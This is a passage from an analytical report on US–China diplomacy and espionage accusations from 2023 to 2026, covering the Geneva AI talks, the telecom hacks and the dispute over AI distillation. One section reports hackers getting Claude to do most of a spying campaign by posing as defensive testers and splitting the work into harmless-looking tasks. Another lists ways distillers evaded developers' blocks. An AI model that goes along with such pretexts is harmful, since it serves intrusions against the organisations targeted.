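The balloon also forced Blinken to decide within about a day, while it was still overhead and the military was advising against shooting it down because of the danger from debris. By the time Raimondo left for China, the hackers could no longer use their stolen key and the hack had been public for almost seven weeks. If Microsoft had published its findings on 16 June, Blinken's second trip might also have been at risk.

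Blinken would have had a better argument for going after the email hack than after the balloon. He had described the balloon as a breach of international law, which does not prohibit hacking for intelligence, and Washington had treated the theft of personnel records in 2015 as ordinary espionage. Christopher Johnson, a former China analyst at the CIA, told Bloomberg that "garden-variety cyber" was not enough to stop the meetings, but that a collision in the South China Sea would be.

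The US government was also slower to accuse China formally over the hack. In July 2021 it had joined the European Union, NATO and other allies in condemning an earlier attack on Microsoft's email software, and Blinken had accused China's Ministry of State Security of sponsoring criminal hackers, according to Lawfare. In July 2023, however, his department said only that it was investigating. George Barnes, deputy director of the NSA, went further, telling a conference on 13 July that the hack was another example of China's determination to penetrate the American government. But the Board's report, which tied the hackers to the Chinese government in detail, is dated March 2024, long after Raimondo's trip.

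As in 2015, US restraint meant that Beijing had no formal accusation to answer. It is hard to measure how much this helped, because the balloon was both more visible than the hack and formally attributed to China. The Pentagon could hardly have declined to identify an object that people could see from the ground.

Both governments wanted to talk in February as well as in August. Biden and Xi had personally agreed on Blinken's first trip, and China's expression of regret suggests that Beijing hoped to save it. By July, however, they had more to lose, because Blinken had been to Beijing, Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen had followed him, and climate envoy John Kerry was about to go. China had received Yellen even though Biden had called Xi a "dictator" days after Blinken's visit.

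Republicans also continued to oppose the policy. Mike Gallagher, who chaired the House committee on competition with China, called it "zombie engagement", and on 2 August three other Republicans opened an inquiry into the hack. They asked the State and Commerce departments for briefings, according to the House Oversight Committee's *Comer, Mace, & Grothman Open Probe into Data Breach of Email Systems* (2023). An administration can provide such briefings without cancelling a trip.

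Washington made the decision in both cases because its cabinet secretaries were the ones travelling. The events of 2023 are therefore a poor guide to how Beijing responds to formal accusations, but they are good evidence that an accuser may also break off contact when the public is watching. Visibility and bad timing together best explain the February decision, and the progress of the talks since June made it easier to go ahead with the August trip.

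The state magazine Beijing Review wrote that stories about Chinese spies or hackers appear at every critical point in the relationship, suggesting that someone times them to do damage. It gave the balloon and the email hack as examples, but the hack fits this explanation badly. The State Department discovered the breach just before Blinken arrived in Beijing, when publicity would have hurt most, and the story came out more than three weeks after he left.

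### The agreement at Woodside

Contacts continued through the autumn. Sullivan met Wang Yi in Malta in September and in Washington in October, according to *Statement by NSC Spokesperson Sean Savett* (2024). Biden and Xi met in Woodside, California, in November.

At Woodside in November 2023, Biden and Xi agreed to resume military communication and counternarcotics cooperation, and to hold government talks on AI. The email hack had been public for four months, and Washington had imposed no known penalty for it. The two sides had not yet settled what the AI talks would cover. In April 2024, the State Department listed AI among the Woodside commitments that Blinken would discuss on another trip to China (Miller, 2024, *Secretary Blinken's Trip to the People's Republic of China*). The first round of AI talks took place in Geneva in May.

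## The Geneva AI talks and the telecom hacks, 2024 to 2025

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 for the AI talks that Biden and Xi had agreed to at Woodside. They never held a second round. Over the next year and a half, Washington accused China of breaking into American telephone companies and the US Treasury, and Beijing accused Washington of attacking the institute that keeps China's official time. None of these accusations is known to have led either government to cancel a meeting. The two governments had not set a date for a second round of AI talks when the telephone hacks became public.

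### Charges seven weeks before the meeting

On 25 March 2024 US prosecutors unsealed charges against seven Chinese nationals whom they linked to the hacking group APT31. The indictment alleged about fourteen years of intrusions against politicians, companies and critics of Beijing. The same day, the US Treasury imposed sanctions on two of the men and on a Wuhan company that it described as a front for the Ministry of State Security. This was formally a harsher step than in 2014, when the United States brought charges without sanctions.

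Beijing denied the allegations but continued its diplomacy. Biden and Xi spoke by phone eight days later, and in late April Blinken announced in Beijing that the AI talks would start within weeks.

Criminal charges against Chinese hackers had become routine by then, and these defendants were not active-duty army officers. The subject of the talks probably mattered more. Unlike the Cyber Working Group, the AI talks were not about hacking, and they gave Beijing a new place to object to American limits on chip exports.

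### The meeting in Geneva

The table draws on short accounts of the meeting from the White House (2024) and the Chinese Foreign Ministry. The newsletter Geopolitechs translated the Chinese account in full.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Chairs | Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department | Yang Tao, head of the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania |
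| Also present | Commerce Department | Science and industry ministries, state planning commission, internet regulator, Communist Party foreign affairs office |
| Wider aim | Global consensus on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI | Global rules on AI, with the United Nations in the lead |
| Complaint | Misuse of AI, "including by the PRC" | US restrictions and pressure on Chinese AI |

Neither account mentions espionage. The American complaint about misuse was about China's use of its own AI. According to the South China Morning Post (2024), a US official told reporters before the meeting that Beijing was deploying AI in civilian, military and national security work in ways that undermined American and allied security. The official also said that American policies to protect technology were "not up for negotiation", although Washington was open to a channel for discussing them. Since October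 2022, those policies had barred companies such as Nvidia from selling their best AI chips to China.

The talks went ahead even though Biden also announced sharp tariff increases on Chinese goods the same day, including a 100 percent tariff on electric cars.

The Geneva talks produced little. CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), the English version of the Chinese account, reports that the two sides recognised that AI brings both opportunities and risks and reaffirmed what their presidents had agreed. PBS News noted that the U.S. and Chinese summaries hinted at the tension between the governments. Neither summary gave a date for another meeting.

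The usual explanation for this poor result is that the delegations were mismatched. Singer (2026) writes in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy specialists who wanted export controls lifted. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, also blame the mismatch for pulling the discussion into politics and trade. They add that the meeting focused on military uses of AI, which neither government's account mentions.

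The lists of agencies only partly support this explanation. A diplomat led the Chinese team, but it included the ministries responsible for science and industry and the regulator that oversees Chinese AI services. The American chairs worked on technology policy at the White House and the State Department, not in laboratories. The two sides' goals seem to have differed more than the makeup of their delegations. A better-matched Chinese team with the same instructions would still have raised chip controls.

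### A second round "at an appropriate time"

The talks next came up in late August 2024, when Sullivan met Wang Yi in Beijing. According to *Wang Yi and U.S. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan Hold Strategic Communication* (2024), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, they agreed to hold a second round of government talks on AI "at an appropriate time". The White House account (2024) mentions only "next steps" on AI safety and risk. Only China, then, put a second round in writing, and its wording left it free to decide when to hold one.

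Beijing treated another new dialogue, on arms control, differently. The two governments had held talks in November 2023, but by June 2024 China had declined to schedule another meeting, according to *China Silent on U.S. Risk Reduction Proposals* (Liang and Kuramitsu, 2024). In July it announced that it was halting the consultations and blamed American arms sales to Taiwan. Beijing was therefore willing that summer to stop a security dialogue openly and give its reason, but it made no such announcement about the AI talks.

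### What the telephone hackers took

In September 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese hackers had entered the networks of American internet providers. Microsoft calls the group Salt Typhoon. The operation then became more widely known in stages, through almost every kind of disclosure.

| Date | Source | What became public |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Press | Intrusions at unnamed internet providers |
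| Early October 2024 | Press | Verizon, AT&T and Lumen among the victims, and possible access to wiretap systems |
| Late October 2024 | FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | An investigation of hackers "affiliated with" China |
| 13 November 2024 | FBI and CISA | The types of data stolen |
| January 2025 | US Treasury | Sanctions on a company in Sichuan |
| August 2025 | Agencies of the United States and twelve other countries | The names of three Chinese companies said to have helped |

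The hackers might have had access for months, according to The Nightly's *Chinese hackers breach US wiretap systems and broadband network*. In their November statement, the FBI and CISA described three kinds of material the hackers took. The largest was customers' call records, which show who called whom and when, so an intelligence service can use them to map a person's contacts. The hackers also obtained the private communications of a limited number of people, most of them in government or politics. In October, officials said the targets included the phones of Trump, then a presidential candidate, and his running mate, JD Vance, as well as people associated with Kamala Harris, according to Fortune (2024).

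The third kind was information about surveillance that American courts had ordered. US telephone companies must be able to intercept a customer's calls when a judge approves it. A foreign intelligence service that can read such orders may learn which of its agents the FBI is watching, and can warn them.

Salt Typhoon was a far more serious intelligence loss than the email hack of 2023, and it continued after it became public. In early December a CISA official said the government could not be certain that the hackers were out of the networks. Under American doctrine, however, it was ordinary espionage, like the theft of the personnel records.

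### The summit in Lima

On 13 November 2024 the FBI and CISA (2024) publicly accused China of "a broad and significant cyber espionage campaign". Three days later Biden and Xi met in Lima, Peru.

Biden expressed deep concern to Xi about Chinese cyberattacks on civilian infrastructure, according to the White House (2024). That wording could cover telephone networks, but it better fits separate intrusions into ports and utilities. Xi replied that no evidence supported the "irrational claim" of cyberattacks from China, according to *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2024).

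At the same meeting they agreed on the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments recorded this in almost identical words in the AI sections of their written accounts. Sullivan told reporters that the two countries had never made such a statement before and had not reached this agreement at Woodside. When a reporter pointed out that China had recently declined to endorse a similar text at a conference in Seoul, Sullivan would not say what had changed, according to the White House (2024) transcript.

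The statement covers only the decision to launch. It does not restrict the use of AI in early warning, targeting or communications, and it provides no way to check compliance. Sullivan saw no imminent risk that anyone would hand nuclear weapons over to AI, and he called the principle a place to start. MacCarthy and Schonander argue that neither government's policy depended on the other's promise, so the two sides only had to negotiate when and how to announce the principle.

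An official accusation three days earlier did no visible harm, partly because the statement required very little of either side and former officials regard nuclear risk as one of the easier subjects. Kimmel, a former US diplomat, asked seven people who had taken part in official US–China dialogues to rate twelve possible topics for AI talks. They gave only two topics, one of them nuclear risk, a better than even chance of progress. The sample is tiny and drawn from Kimmel's professional contacts.

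The accusation was also easy for Beijing to tolerate, since the FBI and CISA named no officers and imposed no penalty. The Lima meeting was Biden's last as president with Xi, and canceling it would have left both leaders without any results.

Blinken's 2023 visit may have been postponed because the balloon was visible or because it was still overhead. Salt Typhoon was also still under way in November 2024, but the public could not see it, and the Lima meeting took place. This suggests that visibility mattered more than whether the operation had ended.

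### The Treasury breach and a private meeting

On 30 December 2024 the Treasury told Congress that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had broken into some of its computers. They had stolen a security key from BeyondTrust, which provided the department with remote technical support. The key let them bypass the service's protections, take control of employees' workstations and read unclassified documents. Beijing called the accusation groundless.

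This hack hit the Treasury, which also ran the economic talks with China. In early January Yellen raised Chinese hacking in a video call with He Lifeng, but the accusation did not end the conversation. On 17 January, three days before Biden left office, the Treasury sanctioned a Shanghai hacker over its own breach and a Sichuan company over Salt Typhoon. Xi and Trump discussed trade and other matters by telephone the same day.

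American officials had meanwhile privately discussed a different hacking campaign, Volt Typhoon, with their Chinese counterparts. Security researchers use that name for hackers who spent years entering the networks of American ports, water utilities and airports. These networks hold few secrets, and US agencies concluded that the hackers wanted to be able to disrupt them in a crisis, such as a war over Taiwan, which makes the campaign more a preparation for sabotage than espionage.

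The two sides met in Geneva for half a day in December 2024. Wang Lei, a senior cyber official in the Chinese Foreign Ministry, indicated that the Volt Typhoon intrusions into U.S. infrastructure resulted from American military support for Taiwan, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in *China admitted its role in Volt Typhoon cyberattacks on U.S. infrastructure* (Paganini, 2025). The Benton Institute's *In Secret Meeting, China Acknowledged Role in U.S. Infrastructure Hacks* describes the Americans as startled, because Chinese officials had usually blamed criminals. The delegations also discussed Salt Typhoon, according to SC Media.

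Schneier's *China Sort of Admits to Being Behind Volt Typhoon* quotes the newspaper's description of Wang's remarks as "indirect and somewhat ambiguous", though most of the American delegation took them as a tacit admission. The account comes from unnamed people on one side. If it is right, it resembles James Lewis's 2013 testimony that Chinese officials were less categorical about hacking in private than in public. Beijing also had a motive to hint at responsibility, because a threat to American infrastructure can deter Washington only if Washington believes it.

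The meeting became public in April 2025, when American and Chinese tariffs had risen above 100 percent and regular talks had largely stopped. A month later, trade negotiators from the two countries also met in Geneva and agreed to cut the tariffs, and the leak had no noticeable effect on their talks.

### China accuses the NSA before trade talks

On 19 October 2025, China's Ministry of State Security accused the NSA of attacking the National Time Service Center in Xi'an. The center generates the standard time that Chinese telephone networks, banks, power grids and the armed forces rely on, so errors in its signal could disrupt all of them.

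The ministry alleged that from March 2022 the NSA exploited a flaw in a foreign phone brand's messaging service to take data from employees' devices. In 2023, the ministry said, the agency used stolen passwords to enter the center's computers. It then allegedly used 42 specialised hacking tools against the internal network until June 2024 and tried to reach the system that produces the most precise time signal. The ministry claimed to have firm evidence but did not publish enough for outsiders to check the charge. The US embassy did not address the details and called China the most active cyber threat to American networks.

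By the ministry's own account, the attacks had ended sixteen months earlier, so it chose when to publicize them. That week was tense. China had announced broad new controls on exports of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics, and Trump had threatened an additional 100 percent tariff from 1 November. He Lifeng and Bessent had just agreed to meet in Malaysia.

They met there on 25 and 26 October, six days after the accusation, and agreed on the outline of a truce. Trump and Xi confirmed it in South Korea on 30 October. The United States dropped the threatened tariff and China delayed its licensing regime for rare earths, according to Malay Mail's *Washington pauses punishing Chinese hackers on rare earths deal* (2025).

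This time China made the accusation, and Washington showed no interest in leaving the talks. The ministry may have wanted to strengthen Beijing's negotiating position, or to answer the thirteen-country statement on Salt Typhoon in August. That statement had not disrupted the trade talks either, and negotiators met in Madrid less than three weeks later. Neither accusation came with a demand that the negotiators had to settle, and both governments badly needed the truce.

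### Anthropic's report

On 13 November 2025 Anthropic, the American company that develops Claude, reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used the model to carry out a spying campaign. The group had targeted about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded in a small number of cases.

The hackers told Claude that it was working for a security firm on defensive tests and gave it the work in small pieces that looked harmless on their own. Claude searched for weak points, wrote code to exploit them, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work, with people stepping in at a few important decisions in each operation. Claude also made mistakes, such as claiming to have obtained passwords that did not work. Some security researchers complained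 that Anthropic had not published the technical details needed to verify its account.

The hackers had not taken the model's weights, and Anthropic closed their accounts.

A company made the accusation, and the US government is not known to have publicly attributed the hacking itself. Chinese officials repeated that Beijing opposes hacking. Eleven days after the accusation, Trump and Xi spoke by telephone, and Trump accepted an invitation to Beijing. An AI dialogue would have been an obvious place to discuss the case, but the two governments had not held one for eighteen months.

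### The sanctions that Washington shelved

In early December 2025 the Financial Times, citing several US officials and others familiar with the matter, reported that Washington had halted plans to sanction the Ministry of State Security over Salt Typhoon, to avoid derailing the trade truce. The administration would also refrain from major new export controls, according to Reuters, which could not immediately verify the report.

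Earlier sanctions had targeted individual hackers and small contractors. Sanctions on the ministry would have hit one of the main organs of the Chinese state, and Beijing could have responded by restricting rare earths again. Axios' *How China is shackling Trump's cyber agenda* (2025) concluded that retaliating against Chinese hackers was a lower priority than managing trade ties, even though Salt Typhoon had targeted Trump's own phone.

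The calm that followed is poor evidence of how much the trade talks could have withstood, as it was after Mnuchin's reported veto of sanctions in 2018. If the newspaper's sources were right, US officials thought that sanctions on the ministry might be too much for the talks.

### Why the AI talks lapsed

aisafetychina, in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, calls the period after May 2024 a "two year freeze". It ended only with the presidents' agreement of May 2026 to hold a new dialogue, which Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported. Nobody announced the end of the Geneva talks, so their lapse has to be explained from the dates and from what each side wanted.

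The timing makes espionage a poor explanation for the lack of a second round of AI talks. None took place in the more than four months between the Geneva meeting and the first reports of Salt Typhoon. In November, when the telephone hacks were front-page news, both presidents described the AI talks as candid and constructive. Officials may have become more wary of sharing technical information with a government that was reading American politicians' messages, but there is no public evidence of this.

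The dispute over chips explains the slow start better. China objected to the American controls in Geneva, and Xi objected again in Lima. Singer writes that in 2024 Washington rejected a "chips for safety" bargain, in which it would have eased the controls in return for Chinese safety commitments. The talks could not give Beijing what it most wanted, so it had little reason to hurry. Washington tightened the controls again in December 2024. But the dispute did not make Beijing refuse to talk, since it had already agreed in August to a second round while complaining about the same restrictions.

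The mismatch between the delegations was partly a result of that dispute. It can explain why the first meeting achieved so little, but it is a weaker explanation for the delay of a second, because governments often meet again after a bad first meeting and send different people. The Geneva talks also lacked a minister in charge and a fixed calendar, so neither government had to explain a delay. Within a week of the meeting, RSIS (2024) warned that talks on AI could not be fully separated from broader US–China relations.

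The delayed talks lapsed because of the change of administration. In Lima, two months before the handover, a reporter asked Sullivan whether he had any assurance that Trump would carry out the agreement on AI. He replied, "No, obviously not." Trump revoked Biden's main order on AI safety on his first day in office, and for most of 2025 his dealings with Beijing centred on tariffs and rare earths. By April, Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) had described the results of the Geneva talks as modest. Other bodies from the Biden years, including Raimondo's commercial working group, also faded.

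Export controls on chips and the lack of a shared agenda therefore best explain why there was no second round under Biden, and the change of president best explains why there was none in 2025. Unofficial contacts support the view that spying was not the obstacle. According to Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), American and Chinese experts in a long-running dialogue on AI and national security kept meeting through periods of high tension because both sides still found it useful. These experts had no power to change export controls and kept their positions when a new president took office.

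## Accusations of copying AI models before the September 2026 summit

When Washington and Beijing returned to AI talks in 2026, American companies and officials were accusing Chinese developers of copying American models. Earlier spying disputes had concerned trade secrets, personnel files or telephone records, but this one concerned AI, the subject of the talks. Three US agencies published the most detailed accusation on 8 September, and the White House announced the AI Dialogue 17 days later.

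The accusers said that Chinese companies had used distillation, which means they had trained their models on the answers of American ones. The accusers did not claim that anyone had taken a model's weights.

### From company complaints to a White House memo

In February 2026, OpenAI told a congressional committee on China that employees of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had bypassed OpenAI's access restrictions and were systematically collecting its models' answers. The same month, Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to Just Security, an American law and policy website. OpenAI and Anthropic had the account records to investigate such activity, but they also had a commercial interest in making the accusations because the Chinese companies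 were selling cheaper competing models.

On 23 April Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, made the complaint official in a memo. It described "coordinated campaigns" that used tens of thousands of proxy accounts to avoid detection and special prompts to expose proprietary information, according to ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in 'Industrial-Scale Campaign'*. Kratsios also played down the long-term damage, arguing that the abilities of distilled models might not last as American companies got better at detecting distillation, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

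The Chinese embassy in Washington called the memo's claims "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. The State Department then cabled American diplomats around the world, asking them to raise the issue with foreign governments. The cable named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, according to TechRadar.

Trump was due in Beijing within weeks of the April memo, which did not prevent the first agreement on new AI talks. When he went in May, he and Xi agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI. The American side had wanted one either before the White House officially took up the dispute or soon after. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai cites a Reuters report that Trump's diplomatic team saw a need for communication channels to avoid accidental conflicts and hoped to use the Beijing meeting to set one up for AI.

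### Chengdu and the threat of sanctions

In July, the two governments discussed distillation privately in Chengdu. US Commerce Department officials told Chinese regulators that collecting American models' answers could sometimes amount to intellectual property theft. The Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting where it did constitute theft, but they made no concrete commitments. This account comes from people familiar with the talks, including a US official. It became public only on 17 November, in a Reuters report that The Straits Times published as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*.

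The public dispute intensified that month after Moonshot released Kimi K3, one of the strongest Chinese models, in mid-July. Kratsios accused the company of taking proprietary functions from Fable, an advanced Anthropic model, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). On 23 July Bessent wrote on social media that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table" for covert, industrial-scale distillation that amounted to theft. The Commerce Department's Entity List names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive certain American goods and technology.

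Bessent's threat carried unusual weight because he led the American side of the trade talks with He Lifeng. It also left some room for agreement, since both Bessent and the Chinese officials in Chengdu accepted that some distillation is legitimate and some could be theft. They disagreed about what the Chinese companies had done.

China's Commerce Ministry replied on 27 July that the threats had no factual or legal basis and were "typical acts of AI hegemony". It said that many American companies had themselves distilled Chinese models, and pointed out that nearly 200 American startups had asked Washington not to cut off access to openly available Chinese models. It warned that China would take "all necessary measures" against any action that substantially harmed its interests. But the ministry also urged Washington to strengthen dialogue on AI, according to Global Times' *China slams US'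 planned probe, sanctions against Chinese AI firms* (2026). After the 2014 indictments, by contrast, Beijing had withdrawn from the Cyber Working Group, the talks closest to the subject of the accusation.

### The advisory of 8 September

In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI named six companies and alleged that they had extracted billions of tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, through millions of requests since at least late 2024. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) gives further details on Z.AI.

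| Company | Alleged period | American models | Alleged purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok | Training data for its R1 and V3 models |
| Moonshot AI | Since mid-2025 | Mainly Claude and GPT | Programming and mathematics; Fable 5 data for Kimi K3 |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Claude and GPT-5 | Programming, customer service and image creation |
| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Claude and Gemini | Reasoning and programming in its M2 model |
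| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Claude and GPT-5 versions | Programming and independent action in its Step 4 model |
| Z.AI | By mid-2026 | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | Step-by-step reasoning |

The agencies said the companies hid their activity by dividing requests among the developers' own services, cloud providers and resellers that removed information about the user. Intermediaries known as "transfer stations" disguised the country a request came from. The companies also bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams, and their software switched to another route when a developer blocked one. In some prompts, they asked a model to write out the reasoning behind an answer it had already given, which could expose reasoning its developer meant to keep hidden, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

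The agencies concluded that distillation was the core of the companies' development strategy, based on the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. This is harder to prove than that the campaigns took place. Developers first train large models on trillions of tokens, so billions of tokens are a small share of the total, though they can matter a great deal in later stages, when developers train a model to reason or write programs. The agencies also called DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it left out the cost of data obtained through distillation.

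Outsiders cannot confirm who sent the requests without the American developers' account records, but they can check the advisory's lists for consistency. DeepSeek's list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, after the period given for the campaign and well after the first version of R1. DeepSeek did release later versions of its models, so the claim may refer to those. Moonshot's list includes gpt-oss-20b, a model whose weights OpenAI had published for anyone to download. These entries do not refute the main accusation, but they suggest that the agencies did not always separate restricted models from openly available ones.

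On Beijing's role, the agencies said only that the companies had acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web pointed out that this meant awareness, not direction, and that even awareness was only "likely". CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* reported a somewhat stronger claim, that political leaders in Beijing tacitly encourage the practice but do not direct it. The agencies did not accuse a state body of carrying out the campaigns in either version.

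The advisory recommended that American developers look for suspicious patterns of use, share information with one another and subtly change the answers they give to suspected distillers. It imposed no penalty on the six companies.

### Evidence from Chinese documents

The best independent evidence came from the November report by Reuters, whose journalists reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. They found that distillation of American models had spread from research into ordinary industrial use.

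Some of the work was fully public. In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and translating them with another OpenAI model. They used the resulting 10,750 bilingual examples to further train a version of Alibaba's Qwen. Alibaba researchers reported in April 2025 that they had used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material for smaller Qwen models in languages other than Chinese. In February 2026, another group from the university, working with the food-delivery company Meituan, described using GPT-4o to help train a model that coordinates several AI agents.

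These documents are strong evidence that Chinese developers learn from American models, and they give some support to the charge against Alibaba. OpenAI restricts the use of its models' output to develop competing models. But openly naming the models used in a paper is different from using fraudulent accounts and disguising locations. The published examples also involve thousands of answers, far fewer than the agencies alleged, and do not show how DeepSeek or Moonshot trained their best models.

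Reuters found limited evidence about the government's role. Official documents encouraged distillation as a way to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, and eight agencies included support for it in a January 2026 policy package. The documents contained no instruction to distil American models. One person familiar with the discussions said that Chinese developers had recently asked the industry ministry where ordinary use of foreign models ended and organised collection began. If so, officials knew of the problem, but not necessarily of the particular campaigns.

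Sources also disagree about how much the practice helped Chinese companies. A US official told Reuters that industrial-scale distillation was the main reason they had narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work gave equal attention to advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

### Two replies from Beijing

China's Foreign Ministry and Commerce Ministry both answered on 9 September, the day after the advisory came out.

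Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said she had not read the specific reports. She asked Washington to carry out the "important common understandings" between the two presidents and to stop making unfounded accusations. She said China's progress came from self-reliance in science and technology and from open cooperation. According to Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China, says FM* (2026), she also said that both countries were major AI powers and should strengthen their cooperation. She wanted all parties to promote AI that was open, inclusive and beneficial to everyone.

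In a longer response, a Commerce Ministry spokesperson called the allegations groundless and without legal basis, and described them as an American attempt to monopolise computing power and suppress competition. The spokesperson said distillation was a "neutral technical approach" that developers around the world, including American ones, used to let models learn from one another, so treating it as an attack revealed American anxiety and a double standard. China would take "resolute countermeasures" if Washington used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese AI companies, according to Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026).

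The charge of a double standard has some support. According to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*, OpenAI had recently noted that Elon Musk admitted in court to using output from OpenAI's models to train models at his company xAI. Caixin Global (2026) reported that American technology companies also disagreed among themselves about distillation. But the Commerce Ministry was defending distillation, which the agencies had already called legitimate. In the remarks that Chen and Li reported, the ministry did not address the accusations of fraudulent accounts and disguised locations.

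The Foreign Ministry asked for cooperation, and the Commerce Ministry made its countermeasures depend on what Washington did next. Neither ministry threatened to stop any talks. None of the six companies responded to requests for comment, according to The Next Web.

### AI enters the trade talks

Less than two weeks later, on 20 September, He Lifeng met Bessent and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer in New York. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the trade consultations as candid and constructive but gave AI only one sentence, so it is unclear whether anyone raised distillation. Berkowitz reported that Bessent had focused on creating the incident channel.

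When the Commerce Ministry announced this first AI session on 24 September, only fifteen days had passed since it threatened countermeasures.

Trump and Xi met at the White House that day. Before the summit, Trump had written that super intelligence, his preferred name for AI, would be a big topic. He wrote that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is" and said China's position was the same. Xi spoke of keeping AI under human control, according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

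The White House released its account of the results late on 25 September, and the Chinese government published its own the next day. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American account's lines on AI. The Chinese column below draws on Xinhua's report of the agreement and on CBS News.

| | American text | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue | AI dialogue between the two governments |
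| Purpose | To "exchange views on risks and benefits" | To discuss risks and benefits |
| Next meeting | By November 2026 | In November |
| Incident channel | "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | Communication mechanism for AI-related incidents |

The American and Chinese accounts differ only in what they call the technology. The White House said both countries had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but China conceded less than that. It continued to write "artificial intelligence", and a spokesperson said only that Beijing attached importance to the American position and respected Washington's wording, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan.

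Neither side's lines on AI mention distillation, intellectual property or the six companies. They also don't define an incident or specify what information the governments would exchange. An agreement to exchange views did not require Chinese developers to change their practices or Washington to withdraw the advisory.

The dialogue played a different role in each government's wider policy. On 28 September Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called communication through it and other channels "integral" to a constructive relationship of strategic stability, a phrase the White House had also used for the relationship as a whole. He repeated that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI worldwide, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S* (2026). Trump was more concerned about the American lead. He told reporters, "I'm not looking to open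 it up", and said the United States would not slow down. He attributed this limit on cooperation to the lead, not to Chinese distillation, so the limit may well have existed without the dispute.

### Was the accusation too mild?

The advisory was in several ways milder than earlier accusations. Nobody faced arrest, no company lost access to American technology because of it, and the agencies did not say that the Chinese state had run the campaigns. Mao could say that she had not read the reports, an answer that would have seemed odd if Chinese officers had been indicted. Beijing could also defend distillation, whereas it has never publicly defended breaking into a company's network.

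The July threat was harsher. After the Treasury secretary publicly raised the possibility of sanctions, the Commerce Ministry responded with its own threat but also asked for more dialogue on AI. On 26 August, the NSA, FBI and the military's Cyber National Mission Force made a more conventional hacking accusation, warning that QTFY, a China-linked hacking group, was targeting military and critical infrastructure (NSA 2026). The New York talks and the summit still took place.

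The absence of a penalty therefore explains the continued talks better than the advisory's cautious wording does. In both July and September, China's Commerce Ministry promised to respond if the United States took action against Chinese companies. Without such action, it was willing to trade accusations and keep talking. That position was easy to hold because Washington had not yet imposed sanctions over distillation.

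### Was it leverage?

The timing of the accusations could be read as preparation for a bargain. The April memo appeared weeks before Trump's visit to Beijing, and the advisory less than three weeks before Xi's visit to Washington. Bessent threatened sanctions and then met He for talks. According to another analysis from Fudan University, the April accusations were a sign that Washington would aim future export controls and sanctions more directly at models and algorithms. The Next Web similarly wrote that such technical advisories usually appear shortly before officials begin to discuss sanctions.

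Washington may have wanted a concession on distillation, but neither government announced one. The Chinese officials in Chengdu had promised nothing concrete, and the September texts did not mention the subject. Washington also did not need to pressure Beijing into AI talks, because Xi had agreed to them in May and both Chinese ministries kept asking for more cooperation on AI. In 2015, by contrast, the threat of sanctions had led to negotiations on the conduct that prompted the threat.

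The events the advisory covers also help explain its date. They include the alleged use of Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, which Moonshot released only in mid-July, and Z.AI's activity up to the middle of the year, so the agencies could not have published those claims much earlier. They could have waited until after the summit, and their decision not to suggests that the White House either wanted the pressure or did not expect much harm from it.

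Bessent's other remarks seem more like a public warning than part of a bargaining plan. On the day of the advisory, he told an audience in Dallas, "The Chinese distill our models and they can never get ahead of us," according to Chan's *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). A negotiator seeking a major concession would have had more reason to stress the damage from distillation. The accusations may have prepared the ground for later sanctions, but there is little sign that they shaped the September agreement.

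### What the leaders had at stake

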